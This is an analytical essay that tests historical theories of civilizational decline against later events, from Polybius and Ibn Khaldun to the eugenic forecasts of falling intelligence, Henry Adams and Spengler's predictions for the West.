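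At first the strongest man leads, as among animals. He becomes a true king once people obey him because they think him just. His descendants inherit the throne, grow used to luxury and become tyrants. The noblest citizens overthrow them and govern well, until their sons, who have never known misfortune, become greedy oligarchs. The people then rule themselves, which lasts as long as some citizens remember the oligarchs. By the time of the founders' grandchildren, people take freedom for granted, and rich men who want power start buying support with gifts. The crowd learns to live at other people's expense, finds a bold leader and turns to violence, until it is under a single master again.

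Polybius compared the weakness inside each form of government to rust in iron or woodworm in timber. He thought a state could slow its decay by mixing the forms. In Rome the consuls acted like kings, the Senate like an aristocracy and the assemblies like a democracy, and each kept the others in check. A single lawgiver, Lycurgus, had designed Sparta's mixed constitution, while the Romans had arrived at theirs by trial and error.

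Polybius still expected Rome to decay. Once a state has survived great dangers and has no rival left, he says, its citizens live more extravagantly and compete more fiercely for office. Ambitious men flatter the people, who become angry and demand most of the power for themselves. The state then takes the fine-sounding names of freedom and democracy but becomes "the worst thing of all, mob-rule".

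The early steps of this forecast match what followed. From 133 BC, when senators killed the reforming politician Tiberius Gracchus, Roman politics grew violent, and rivals for office courted the poor with land and cheap grain. Sallust's picture of 63 BC could almost come from Polybius, with its ruined nobles and its city crowd that preferred public handouts to work. (Sallust had probably read Greek theories of this kind, so he isn't an entirely independent witness.)

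Polybius was less accurate about the outcome. He expected mob-rule under the name of democracy, but the mob never governed Rome. Generals with loyal armies fought over it until Augustus won and established a monarchy, which he described as a restored Republic. A defender could reply that mob-rule leads to monarchy in Polybius's cycle, so Rome just passed through one stage quickly, but a theory with seven stages makes such replies easy.

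Polybius also gave no date for his forecast. Someone who understands the cycle, he writes, may "be wrong in his estimate of the time the process will take", but will very seldom mistake the stage a state has reached or the form it will take next. The crisis began within a few decades of his writing about Rome's constitution, but he could have claimed the same success if it had begun in AD 300. He also excluded outside causes of decay, saying that they follow no fixed rule, so his theory does not cover the invasions of the fifth century.

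Some of the forecast may be hindsight. According to *Polybius on the Roman Constitution* (1943), scholars have long recognised serious contradictions in Book 6. For example, Polybius first says that Rome's future is hard to foretell because its constitution is so complicated, but soon afterwards says that his method suits Rome better than any other state. The Italian historian Gaetano De Sanctis attributed the contradictions to two unreconciled drafts. Polybius lived until about 118 BC, so if the passages on Rome's decay belong to a later draft, he could have written them after the violence had started. The classicist Frank Walbank thought that Polybius sometimes forced the evidence to fit his pattern, but called his attempt to apply Greek theory to Rome "a striking innovation".

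### Ibn Khaldun's three generations

Ibn Khaldun gave a number, which Polybius would not do. He grew up in Tunis and served several North African rulers before retiring to the countryside for a few years. There, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ibn Khaldūn*, he completed *The Muqaddimah*, the introduction to his history of the world, in 1377.

Ibn Khaldun's central idea is *asabiyya*, or group feeling, the solidarity that makes people willing to fight and die for one another. It is strongest among desert tribes, who live hard lives and depend on their kin. A tribe with enough of it can conquer the settled lands and found a dynasty, but holding power then destroys that solidarity.

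- The leader keeps the glory for himself and holds his old companions down. Their children see military service as a job, and few people will die for a wage.
- Luxury costs money. The ruler has to raise his followers' allowances, but tax revenue has a limit, so he can pay fewer soldiers. Tastes grow more expensive and the same thing happens again, until the army is too small to stop an attack.
- People who grow up in comfort lose their toughness and skill in war.

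Ibn Khaldun describes a dynasty's decline over three generations. The first still has the habits of the desert. The second has seen them in its parents and keeps some of them. The third has forgotten them and needs others to defend it. He counts a generation as forty years, so a dynasty lasts about 120 years, "a few more or a few less". When the time is up, the end "cannot be put off for a single hour".

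He based the number on the 120 years that physicians and astrologers of the time gave as the natural span of a human life, not on a count of dynasties. He took the forty-year generation from the time the Israelites spent in the desert. The number can still be compared with how long dynasties actually lasted. The table lists the five main dynasties of the Maghreb (north-west Africa) from the Almoravids to the Ottoman conquests of the sixteenth century.

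| Dynasty | In power | Length in years |
|---|---|---|
| Almoravids | 1050s–1147 | About 95 |
| Almohads | 1147–1269 | 122 |
| Hafsids | 1229–1574 | 345 |
| Zayyanids | 1235–1557 | 322 |
| Marinids | 1244–1465 | 221 |

The Almoravids and Almohads fit the theory well, though counting the Almohads from the start of their movement in the 1120s would add about 25 years. Both had fallen long before Ibn Khaldun wrote. The other three dynasties were still in power in 1377, when all had already passed 120 years, and they lasted another 197, 180 and 88 years. The theory therefore fit the dynasties that had already ended but failed to predict how long the surviving ones would last.

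Ibn Khaldun allowed for three exceptions. A large dynasty takes longer to fall because its provinces break away one at a time. A dynasty may also survive because nobody attacks it, and a ruler can gain time by recruiting hardy outsiders, as the rulers of Egypt did with slave soldiers. The second exception cannot explain the survival of the Zayyanids or the Hafsids, because the Marinids captured their capitals in 1337 and 1347 and both dynasties recovered. The third might, since both hired Arab tribesmen. But most rulers in the region did the same, so if hiring them exempts a dynasty, the theory applies to few dynasties there. Five neighbouring dynasties are also a small sample, and statistics on several hundred states give a better test of whether states weaken with age.

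Ibn Khaldun had reasons to expect dynasties to be short-lived. AramcoWorld (2006) describes the "extreme instability" of most of the dynasties he served, and attributes his outlook partly to this and the Black Death. But the changes of power he saw firsthand were mostly within ruling families, and a dynasty can survive many such coups.

Polybius and Ibn Khaldun both blame decline on heirs. The reigns of Roman emperors offer limited evidence against this. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020), a survival study of the western emperors from 26 BC to AD 395, found that those who inherited the throne tended to rule longer before a violent death than those who gained it in other ways. Heirs may have lasted longer because subjects accepted their claim, not because they ruled well.

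A recent version of the theory also makes a dated forecast. In *Scientific prediction in historical sociology* (2006), Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, adapted a model loosely based on Ibn Khaldun to Saudi Arabia. It predicted that government debt would become unmanageable in 5 to 20 years and that the state would collapse soon afterwards. Turchin proposed to compare this over two decades with a rival scenario, in which the kingdom avoids a crisis by reforming its economy and liberalising its politics. Two decades later, the Saudi state has not collapsed. High oil prices had let it pay off almost all its debt by 2014, though it has borrowed a good deal since. The rival scenario has not come true either, because the kingdom has reformed its economy without liberalising its politics. Turchin had warned that oil prices would affect the timing, so a defender could ask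 for more years, but the forecast could not be tested without a new deadline.

*Does History Cycle?* puts the length of Ibn Khaldun's cycles at about a century or less in Islamic societies, compared with two or three centuries in Christian ones. If that is right, Ibn Khaldun may have described his own region's politics fairly well but wrongly tied the cycle to the life of a dynasty.

None of these writers attached a probability to a prediction or compared it with a baseline, though Ibn Khaldun allowed for exceptions by writing "as a rule". They differ more on the other three of the five questions.

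| Author | Predicted outcome | By when | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesiod | Zeus destroys the race of iron | When babies are born grey-haired | Grey-haired babies and no destruction |
| Sallust and Livy | None stated | No date | Nothing |
| Horace | Children worse than their parents | The next generation | Nothing he named |
| Plato | Each constitution turns into the next | No date | Changes in another order |
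| Polybius | Rome falls into mob-rule | "Some day" | A change to some other government |
| Ibn Khaldun | Attackers destroy the dynasty | After about 120 years | Many dynasties that survive attack and last far longer |

### Gibbon's forecast for Europe

Edward Gibbon knew most of these authors well but drew a more cheerful conclusion. In 1781 he ended the third volume of his history with a short essay, "General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West", in which he asked whether barbarians could do to modern Europe what they had done to Rome. He used "barbarians" to mean nomads and other peoples without settled government, such as the Huns and the Goths.

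Gibbon thought barbarians could not conquer Europe, and gave three reasons. Russia and China had taken over most of the steppe, so few independent nomads remained. Europe consisted of many competing states, and an invader would have to defeat them one after another, whereas Rome's subjects had relied on a single government. Most importantly, war now depended on cannon and fortresses, which require mathematics, chemistry and industry. Barbarians would have to learn these things first, so "before they can conquer, they must cease to be barbarous". If Europe fell anyway, he expected its civilization to survive in America.

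Gibbon's forecast is better than most of the predictions of decline. He gave no date, but unlike a prediction that something will happen some day, his prediction that it would never happen could be refuted by one successful invasion at any time. He also explained why the conditions that destroyed Rome no longer held, as Popper would later ask of anyone who extends a trend. The outcome is fairly clear, since no such invasion has come in nearly 250 years.

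Gibbon's forecast that nomads would not overrun western Europe was not very bold, because none had done so for centuries and anyone who expected no change would have said the same. His essay is also more reassuring than his argument justifies. He thought that Europe's own wars were moderate and indecisive, and that competition between its states kept them vigorous and restrained their rulers. The French Revolution began eight years later. He had also written that a savage conqueror would have to defeat the armies of Germany and the nobles of France before reaching the Atlantic, but the conquerors who controlled most of the continent by 1812 and again by 1942 came from France and Germany.

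## Degeneration and exhaustion as nineteenth-century science

Gibbon expected mathematics and chemistry to protect Europe from barbarians. In the following century, several writers used science to argue that Europe was declining from within. Doctors wrote about damaged heredity, and historians with some knowledge of physics wrote about energy running down. The biological argument eventually led to a forecast about average intelligence that researchers could check by testing schoolchildren.

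### Morel, Gobineau and Nordau

In 1857 the French psychiatrist Bénédict Morel defined degeneration as "a morbid deviation from an original type". He thought that drink, bad food or unhealthy air could damage parents' nerves, and that their children inherited the damage in a worse form. In his account, a nervous temperament in one generation became epilepsy or hysteria in the next, then insanity, then severe mental disability and sterility. Since sterile people leave no descendants, his theory implied that particular families would die out, but not that whole populations would decline.

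The French diplomat Arthur de Gobineau had already applied heredity to whole civilizations in an essay of 1853–1855. He claimed that a superior white race had founded every great civilization and that each fell when its rulers intermarried with their subjects. He guessed that human dominion over the earth would last 12,000 to 14,000 years in all, and that the better part was over. Modern genetics doesn't support his ranking of races, and he named no observation that would have counted against it.

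Max Nordau's *Degeneration* (1892) extended Morel's diagnosis to art. Nordau, a Hungarian-born physician, found symptoms of nervous disease in Wagner, Ibsen, Nietzsche and Zola. He argued that degenerates, like cholera bacilli, had always existed but caused an epidemic only when conditions favoured them. He believed that railways, newspapers and telegrams had exhausted a whole generation and left it open to infection.

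Near the end of the book, Nordau describes life if this exhaustion gets much worse. Cities would have suicide clubs, and surgeons would cut the nerves of dogs to stop them barking. He then asks whether it will come to this and answers, "Well, no; I think not." He forecast a recovery from the decline he diagnosed. The table separates his conditional predictions from what he expected to happen.

| Nordau's prediction | Status | What happened |
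|---|---|---|
| Houses for taking ether, chloral and hashish replace taverns | If exhaustion worsened | Cannabis shops opened in a few countries, but bars survived |
| People of the same sex can marry | If exhaustion worsened | Legal in the Netherlands from 2001 and now in more than 35 countries |
| The law forbids detailed press reports of suicides | If exhaustion worsened | New Zealand restricts them by law; many countries have voluntary guidelines |
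| Schools teach for two hours a day at most, and no show lasts over half an hour | If exhaustion worsened | Neither happened |
| Poets publish single letters or blank coloured pages | If exhaustion worsened | A few avant-garde poets published letters, including the Lettrists in 1940s Paris |
| By about 2000, people live at ease with constant telephone calls, flying machines and ten thousand acquaintances | Expected | Right about the technology; the ease is hard to judge |
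| The hysteria passes and degenerates die out | Expected | Nobody can tell, because doctors gave up both diagnoses |
| Art finds no new forms | Expected | Cinema arrived within three years and abstract painting within about twenty |
| Painters give up subjects like the goddess of dawn | Expected | Largely right |
| Places grow alike, with standard railway buildings from China to the Sahara | Expected | Largely right |

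Nordau's correct prediction of same-sex marriage shows that a forecast can come true without supporting the theory behind it. He imagined that homosexuals would become numerous enough to elect a majority of deputies like themselves, but mostly heterosexual voters and legislators changed the law. The change is evidence of nervous exhaustion only to someone who already regards homosexuality as a symptom of it.

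His forecast of recovery was hard to refute. He wrote that if people could not get used to the new inventions, they would give them up, let the railways disappear and go back to the country, so humanity would adapt "in any case". The forecast would fail only if people kept the inventions and stayed ill, and he gave no measure of the illness.

Nordau was a better observer of technology than critic. He thought he could predict the future of art "with tolerable clearness", but those predictions were his plainest failure, and the writers he called degenerate are still in print. In 1937 the Nazis exhibited confiscated modern art in Munich as "degenerate", a term that Nordau, a Jew and a leading Zionist, had made popular.

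### The forecast that intelligence would fall

Morel had expected degenerate families to die out. By the early twentieth century, many hereditarians, who held that people mostly inherit their abilities, feared that these families would multiply instead. Birth rates had fallen furthest among the professional classes, so the families that hereditarians considered least able now had the most children.

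The British psychologist Raymond Cattell tried to measure the effect. According to a 1937 review of his book *The Fight for Our National Intelligence*, he worked under the auspices of the Eugenics Society, which wanted to improve the population by influencing who had children. He tested children in an industrial city and a rural area, and found that those with lower scores came from larger families. An article in The Spectator (1937) argued that because people with lower test scores have more children and largely pass their ability on, the average intelligence quotient (IQ) was falling by about one point every ten years. It predicted that school attainment would drop by about six months in a generation, delinquency would keep rising, and "escapist" best-sellers would crowd out serious novels.

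In *Intelligence and Fertility* (1940), the geneticist Fraser Roberts explained how to estimate the average intelligence of the next generation. Few adults will sit a test, and schooling and work distort their results, so researchers tested children and counted their siblings. Among schoolchildren in Bath, 51 percent of the lowest-scoring group had at least four siblings, compared with 16 percent of the highest-scoring group. The researchers also measured how closely siblings resembled each other. From these figures they could calculate the next generation's average by weighting each family by its size.

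Cattell had put the fall at three points per generation, but his test produced a wider spread of scores than the standard Binet test. Fraser Roberts converted his figure to between 1.5 and 2 Binet points, and the Bath data gave a little over 1.5. A small shift in an average has a large effect at the extremes. With the usual standard deviation of 15, a fall from 100 to 98.5 cuts the share of people above 130 from about 2.3 percent to 1.8 percent, a loss of about a fifth. Fraser Roberts wrote that a long decline at that rate "could only be described as catastrophic".

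Counting siblings misses adults who have no children. In 1962, after the forecast had already failed, the American geneticists James Higgins, Elizabeth Reed and Sheldon Reed found that childless adults were especially common among people with very low scores, and that including them removed most of the difference in fertility.

### What the tests found

Scotland happened to have a baseline, because on 1 June 1932 its schools had tested 87,498 children born in 1921, about 95 percent of those at school (Deary 2013, *An intelligent Scotland*). The organisers had wanted to study examinations, not fertility. In 1945 the Population Investigation Committee, a British research body, proposed repeating the survey to see whether intelligence had fallen. In June 1947 the schools gave the same test to children born in 1936, 70,805 of them according to *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence* (Krebs 2019).

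The average had risen by 2.284 points on the test, or roughly two IQ points, according to *Brain structural differences between 73- and 92-year olds matched for childhood intelligence*, which uses the surveys to match old people by their childhood scores.

Cattell also repeated his own 1936 survey of Leicester. He tested ten-year-olds there in 1949 and reported in 1950 that the average score had risen by about 1.3 points. To his credit, he described the study in its title as the test of a thirteen-year prediction.

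Intelligence test scores kept rising in Britain and elsewhere, a trend called the Flynn effect after the psychologist James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Prospect's *Back when Britain was brainy* puts the average gain at three points per decade, though it varies between countries. The encyclopedia entry *Flynn effect* cites a study in which British children gained 14 points on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with patterns, between 1942 and 2008.

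| Test | Years | Change at one point lost per decade | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish surveys | 1932–1947 | −1.5 | About +2 |
| Leicester | 1936–1949 | −1.3 | About +1.3 |
| British children, Raven's matrices | 1942–2008 | −6.6 | +14 |

Deary reports that Godfrey Thomson, the Edinburgh professor who chaired the 1947 survey, wondered whether children had simply become used to such tests, and thought the rise in scores might still hide an inherited decline. Practice may account for part of a two-point gain, but it is a less plausible explanation for gains that lasted decades after tests had become familiar.

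The rise in test scores could be masking an inherited decline, but the decline would have to be small. In 2017 the geneticist Augustine Kong and colleagues found that genetic variants associated with longer education had become slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. A score combining these variants fell by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade, and the researchers thought the full genetic effect might be two or three times as large. A Flynn effect of three IQ points per decade is a rise of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is still many times larger.

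### The premise that failed

Both stated premises had some support. Scottish children from large families still had lower average scores in 1947. Heredity also matters, and Deary reports a DNA study that attributed 40 to 50 percent of the differences in older people's cognitive abilities to genes. The forecast failed because it also depended on an unstated premise, that nothing else would change the average much. Fraser Roberts came close to stating this premise when he described native endowments that "neither he nor anyone else can change".

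That premise confuses differences between people with the level of the whole group. For example, tall parents tend to have tall children, yet Danish men born in 1980 were on average five centimetres taller than those born in 1940, according to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*. Test scores rose over the same birth years. Heredity can explain much of why one Dane is taller than another, but the whole population can still become taller when everyone eats better.

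Some psychologists had foreseen the problem. *Almost Forgotten Research Contexts* describes how the German psychologist William Stern argued against eugenicists who treated intelligence as a fixed quantity, hardly influenced by the environment.

Researchers still disagree about what raised the scores. In the Danish data, family size, height and schooling together account for 99.6 percent of the variation between birth years, but almost any quantities that change steadily over forty years will correlate that well. Flynn thought people had adapted to a more complex world. Krebs argues that Scottish children born in 1936 absorbed less lead than those born in 1921, thanks to new housing, fewer shipyard jobs and more milk, but nobody measured lead in either group. The forecast was wrong whichever explanation is right, because it predicted that scores would fall regardless of changes in schooling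 or lead exposure.

In several countries, including Norway, Denmark and Finland, scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested whether this was the decline Cattell expected, using the scores of Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose until the mid-1970s birth years and then fell. If the fall had come from less able parents having more of the children, it should not appear between brothers, who have the same parents. But Bratsberg and Rogeberg found both the rise and the fall between brothers, after allowing for birth order, so the cause must be something that changed between the brothers' childhoods, such as schooling, reading habits or health. Their study doesn't identify which, and it covers only men in one country.

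The side prediction that crime would rise did come true. Recorded crime in England and Wales rose about tenfold between 1950 and 1990, but test scores were also rising, so falling intelligence cannot have been the reason.

### The harm done by eugenic policy

By 1937 governments were acting on the same reasoning. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, under laws that began with Indiana's in 1907. Germany sterilised about 400,000 under a law of 1933, and from 1939 its doctors murdered at least 200,000 disabled people. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between the 1930s and the 1970s, many of them under pressure. Forecasts of hereditary decline were one motive among several, and they let officials present the sterilisations as protection for future generations.

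In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise a young woman named Carrie Buck. The state had classed her, her mother and her baby daughter as feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." After the operation, Buck's daughter, Vivian, made her school's honour roll.

The proposals in The Spectator were milder: birth-control clinics for the poor, and scholarships and child allowances to encourage abler parents. Britain never passed a sterilisation law. But the campaign continued after the forecast failed. In the 1960s the physicist William Shockley called for sterilisation programmes and barriers to parenthood aimed at Black and poor Americans, according to *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*. *Racism, Eugenics and Testing*, by FairTest, an American group critical of standardised tests, quotes a 1993 newsletter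 from a foundation Cattell started. More than forty years after his own data contradicted the forecast, the foundation still wanted to "lessen the excessive birth rate in the below 100 IQ range".

### Henry Adams and the rule of phase

Physics offered another reason to expect decline. In 1852 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that useful energy tends to dissipate. He later concluded that the sun would go cold within some millions of years unless it had an unknown source of heat, which turned out to be nuclear fusion. The economist William Stanley Jevons worried about Britain's coal, which geologists could estimate, but the American historian Brooks Adams treated the energy of a whole society as something it could use up.

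His brother Henry, also a historian, tried to calculate when. In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", finished on 1 January 1909 and published after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919), he treated human thought as a substance that changes state like water. The physicist Willard Gibbs had shown how temperature and pressure determine whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas. Henry replaced pressure with "attraction", the pull of nature's forces on the mind, and temperature with "acceleration", then divided history into phases.

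- In the Religious Phase, people explained the world by hidden powers like themselves.
- The Mechanical Phase began around 1600 with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes.
- The Electric Phase began around 1900, after electromagnetism and radium had made the older physics seem inadequate.
- The Ethereal Phase would be one of pure mathematics and metaphysics.

To date the phases, Adams assumed that thought moves in each one at the square of its earlier speed, as in the series 6, 36, 1296. The time each phase takes shrinks correspondingly, so that it lasts the square root of the one before:

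Tₙ₊₁ = √Tₙ

If the Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, the Religious Phase before it lasted 300², or 90,000 years. The Electric Phase would last √300 years, which Adams rounds to 17.5, and so end in 1917. The Ethereal Phase would last √17.5 years, or a little over four, so thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. Adams also considers a Mechanical Phase a century longer, which moves the limit to about 2025. Elsewhere he suggests that the phase might have ended around 1870, when the dynamo came into use, but he doesn't work out the resulting date for the limit.

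| End of Mechanical Phase | Its length in years | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Limit of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 270 | 16.4 | 4.1 | 1890 |
| 1900 | 300 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 1921 |
| 2000 | 400 | 20.0 | 4.5 | About 2025 |

On the first assumption, thought would have reached its limit nineteen years before Adams wrote the essay. Adding a century moves the date of the limit by more than a hundred years. Adams called the effect "negligible", but that is true only of the length of the last phase, which grows by a few months.

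A worse problem with the arithmetic is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit, and nothing in Adams's physics favours years over months. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but if the same period is counted as 30 decades, the square root is about 5.5 decades, or 55 years. Counting in decades puts the limit of thought in 1978, while months put it in 1905 and centuries around 2205.

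The rule does not produce a final phase either. Phases of 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years would follow the one of about four years. Because repeated square roots never fall below one, the phases could go on forever, each lasting at least a year. Adams stopped at ether because he believed only pure thought lay beyond it. He considered ether, the invisible medium supposed to carry light, as "undeniable as a granite rock", but Einstein had shown in 1905 that physics could do without it.

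Even if the date were sound, nobody could check the forecast, because Adams doesn't say what would happen. Thought might settle into "an indefinitely long stationary period", or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as water turning to steam. An admirer could have cited the success of general relativity in 1919 as a sign that thought was dissolving into mathematics, and a sceptic could have answered that physicists worked out quantum mechanics in the mid-1920s, after thought was supposed to have reached its limit. Adams gives no rule for deciding between them, and if the scheme doesn't fit the facts, he tells the physicist to "assign new values to his variables". Cattell's estimate was cruder, but he said what would fall and roughly how fast, so two rounds of school tests were enough to refute it.

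Adams may not have wanted his ideas tested. He insisted that his pessimism came from science, but James (1987), a professor of English, attributes it to a religious temperament, saying that Adams longed for the absolute and found chaos. In the essay, Adams says that a historian without the necessary training in physics may guess at the answer "merely for the amusement of guessing".

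## The civilization as an organism: Spengler and Toynbee

The German writer Oswald Spengler believed that civilizations are alive. He thought physics, which Henry Adams had used as a model for history, was the wrong model because mathematical laws describe dead things. In *The Decline of the West*, Spengler (1918) argued that all civilizations pass through the same stages of life in the same order, so someone who had studied the dead ones could work out the future of his own. He called this "the venture of predetermining history" and gave dates as late as 2200.

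Spengler was a schoolteacher with a doctorate on the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. David Engels, in *Oswald Spengler and the Decline of the West*, writes that Spengler loathed teaching and that a small inheritance let him quit in 1911 to write. He chose his title in 1912 and had a complete manuscript when the First World War broke out, so the book was not a response to Germany's defeat, although many Germans read it as one. Rojek (2018), in *The longue durée of Spengler's thesis of the decline of the West*, reports that the first volume came out in summer 1918 and sold over 100,000 copies in Germany. The second volume followed in 1922.

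### Reading the future from dead cultures

Spengler starts by dividing world history into separate high cultures, each tied to the region where it arose. He sees no single line of progress from the ancient world to the modern one, because mankind, he writes, has no more of a plan than "the family of butterflies or orchids". Engels counts nine cultures: Egyptian, Babylonian, Indian, Chinese, Greco-Roman (which Spengler calls Classical), Arabian, Mexican, Western and Russian. Rojek counts eight, leaving out the Russian culture, which Spengler thought was only beginning.

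Spengler believed that each culture has a soul, a basic feeling about the world that its people express in everything they make. In his account, Classical people felt at home with single, bounded bodies, so they carved statues, studied Euclid's geometry and lived in small city-states. Western people, he thought, long for infinite space. He called their soul Faustian, after Goethe's restless scholar, and saw it in calculus, perspective painting, railways, long-range guns and bank credit. He thought that one culture could borrow another's forms but never really understand them.

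Spengler then gives every culture a limited life. He argues that nobody expects a thousand-year-old oak to be just starting its real growth, or a caterpillar to keep growing for years, and he sees no reason why the West should be different. But he had only a handful of cultures to generalize from, far fewer than the oaks and caterpillars people have observed.

Spengler used "culture" and "civilization" for two phases in the life of the same society. During the culture phase, people create new religions, arts and forms of government. By the civilization phase, they have nothing new to express, and their energy goes into money, engineering and conquest. A few enormous cities draw talent away from the provinces, and their inhabitants are clever, irreligious and rootless. He saw the Classical world's move from culture to civilization as the passage from the Greeks to the Romans. He dated that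 change to the fourth century BC and the West's to the nineteenth century.

Finally, Spengler lines the cultures up by stage, calling two people or events "contemporary" if they belong to the same stage, however many centuries separate them. Alexander the Great is contemporary with Napoleon, Aristotle with Kant, and the Trojan War with the Crusades. He rejects the common comparison of Napoleon with Julius Caesar because he places Caesar at a later stage, one the West had yet to reach. He then predicts the West's next stage from what followed the same point in older cultures.

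The tables at the end of the first volume give the dates. This is a shortened version of the political one.

| Stage | Egypt | Classical world | China | The West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feudalism | 2900–2400 BC | 1100–650 BC | 1300–800 BC | 900–1500 |
| Mature states, ending in revolution | 2150–1680 BC | 650–300 BC | 800–480 BC | 1500–1800 |
| Rule of money ("democracy") | 1680–1580 BC | 300–100 BC | 480–230 BC | 1800–2000 |
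| Caesarism | 1580–1350 BC | 100 BC–AD 100 | 250 BC–AD 26 | 2000–2200 |
| Hardening and decay | 1350–1205 BC | AD 100–300 | AD 25–220 | After 2200 |

By Caesarism, Spengler means the personal rule of strong men who defeat the power of money by force, while constitutions survive only as empty forms. He expected this despotism to grow gradually cruder. (Project Gutenberg's text prints the Western dates as 1000–1200, an obvious slip. Wikipedia's *Oswald Spengler* also has two centuries of Caesarism starting in about 2000.)

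Spengler's dates are less exact than they look. By his figures, the rule of money lasted 200 years in the Classical world and 250 in China. In Egypt it lasted 100 years, or 208 with the alternative starting date he gives in brackets. If it began in the West in 1800, Caesarism would follow in 1900, 2000, 2008 or 2050, depending on the precedent. Spengler used the Classical precedent because he thought Rome would "always give us the key" to the Western future.

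### *Man and Technics*

In 1931 Spengler published *Man and Technics*, a short book about technology. He thought technique was a way of fighting and was older than any tool, since a lion uses technique when it outwits a gazelle. In his view, humans differ from other predators because they can invent new techniques. They began with the hand and the weapon, and later used speech to organise many people around one plan. From then on, a few people made the plans and many carried them out, and Spengler thought the many came to resent it.

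In his account, Western people built machines mainly because they wanted to master nature, and only secondarily because machines were useful. But they end up subject to the machine, because owners, engineers and workers all have to do what it requires. He complained that big cities had so many cars that walking was quicker, and that industry was destroying forests, altering the climate and wiping out animal species. Engels calls the book "visionary", and its passages on the environment do read like something written forty years later.

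Spengler expected Western technology to fail for three reasons. Gifted people would turn away from engineering, workers would rebel against their leaders, and Western firms had taught their methods to the rest of the world. Writing in openly racial terms, he predicted that "coloured" workers, who were just as skilful and accepted lower wages, would take over the industries of the "white" countries. Non-Western peoples would then have no use for machines, which he believed they valued only as a weapon against the West, and the railways would become as dead as the Roman roads. He saw no way out and wrote that "optimism is cowardice". He thought the honourable course was to stay at one's post, like the Roman soldier who supposedly died at Pompeii because nobody had relieved him.

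Spengler was right that industry would move. China alone now accounts for more than a quarter of the world's manufacturing. The rest of his argument has held up poorly. Universities train far more engineers than they did in 1931, and Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China have kept developing machines long after they stopped needing them to resist Western armies. Technology also outlives the culture that invented it more easily than he allowed. People everywhere still use paper, which the Chinese were making under the Han dynasty, during the last stage of their culture in his table.

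### Ten predictions

Spengler described the future of the West in some detail, and Engels thinks scholars should compare these prophecies with events. The table below does this for ten of them, taken from both volumes of *The Decline of the West*, *Man and Technics*, and a remark Spengler reportedly made in 1936.

| Prediction | Published | Due | How specific | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western cities of ten to twenty million people | 1922 | "Long after A.D. 2000" | Clear size, loose date | Hit on size, but far too late |
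| Birth rates fall and the population shrinks for centuries | 1922 | No date | Direction only | Hit on births; shrinkage not yet due |
| Wars of annihilation, imperialism, and personal rule in place of constitutions | 1918 | By 2000 | Clear date, loose outcome | Hit on wars, miss on the rest |
| Caesarism | 1918 | 2000–2200 | Two-century window | Not yet due |
| The conflicts in Ibsen's plays lose their meaning | 1918 | About 1950 | Clear date, loose outcome | Miss |
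| Mathematics has reached its conclusion | 1918 | Already, with Riemann (died 1866) | Fairly clear | Miss |
| Architecture becomes empty and pretentious | 1918 | From 2000 | Matter of taste | Too vague to judge |
| Germany leads the West in its final stage | 1922 | No date | Names the country | Miss so far |
| Industry moves to low-wage countries outside the West | 1931 | No date | Direction only | Hit |
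| The German Reich ceases to exist | 1936 | Within ten years | Clear | Hit, if he said it |

Spengler's prediction about cities is the one his admirers can cite most easily. In the second volume of *The Decline of the West* (1922, translated in 1928), he foresaw cities spread over "enormous areas of country-side", with traffic that his contemporaries would think mad. Greater New York passed ten million people by 1950, and the Tokyo area now has more than thirty million. But London already had over seven million in 1921, so anyone who expected cities to keep growing would have predicted much the same, and probably sooner. Most of the largest cities today are also outside the West, in countries that Spengler thought had finished their development or never started it.

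Spengler's explanation for falling birth rates has held up better than his theory that cultures grow old. He noticed that educated city people had started to treat having children "as a question of pro's and con's", and thought that people who weigh the reasons for having children will have few. Fertility in all the large Western countries is now below about 2.1 children per woman, the level that keeps a population stable without immigration. But his theory gave no reason to expect the baby boom of the 1940s and 1950s that came before this, and most Western populations are still larger than in 1922. Fertility has fallen even lower in China and South Korea. On Spengler's scheme, Chinese culture finished its real history some 1,800 years ago, so its old age cannot explain why Chinese fertility fell in the late twentieth century, but city life, schooling and contraception can.

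His ancient evidence for depopulation is weak too. He believed that the Roman Empire emptied out during the long peace of the second century AD, but many historians think its population peaked then, just before the plague of the 160s. He also wrote that the Maya "literally vanished" soon after the Spanish conquest and were probably already dying out from within, though several million people speak Mayan languages today.

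The twentieth century is the first real test of the tables, because Spengler dated the stage that ended in 2000. The Second World War was certainly a war of annihilation, though he was writing in the middle of the First. By 2000, however, all the large Western countries had working constitutions and competitive elections, including the former dictatorships of Germany, Italy and Spain, and the Western empires had gone. An essay in the American magazine VQR treats the postwar contraction of the West's territory as a reason to reread Spengler. The contraction was certainly a loss of power, but someone who trusted his table in 1918 would have expected Western empires to grow. Spengler thought this stage of a civilization would be imperialist and took Cecil Rhodes as his model for it, and Rome at the same stage was conquering the Mediterranean.

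Caesarism is the prediction people argue about most. Rojek sees Caesarist tendencies in the Brexit vote and in politicians such as Donald Trump, Marine Le Pen, Geert Wilders and Vladimir Putin. Putin cannot count, because Spengler put Russia in a different and much younger culture. Brexit is a poor example because a referendum is a constitutional procedure. Trump is a better candidate, but American voters removed him in 2020, and a ruler whom voters can remove is not yet a Caesar. The prediction could still come true, since the period Spengler gave for it began in 2000 and has more than 170 years left. But it is also too easy to confirm. Spengler himself took Mussolini for an early symptom, and if strongmen count in both the 1920s and the 2020s, the starting date of 2000 does not limit what counts as a success.

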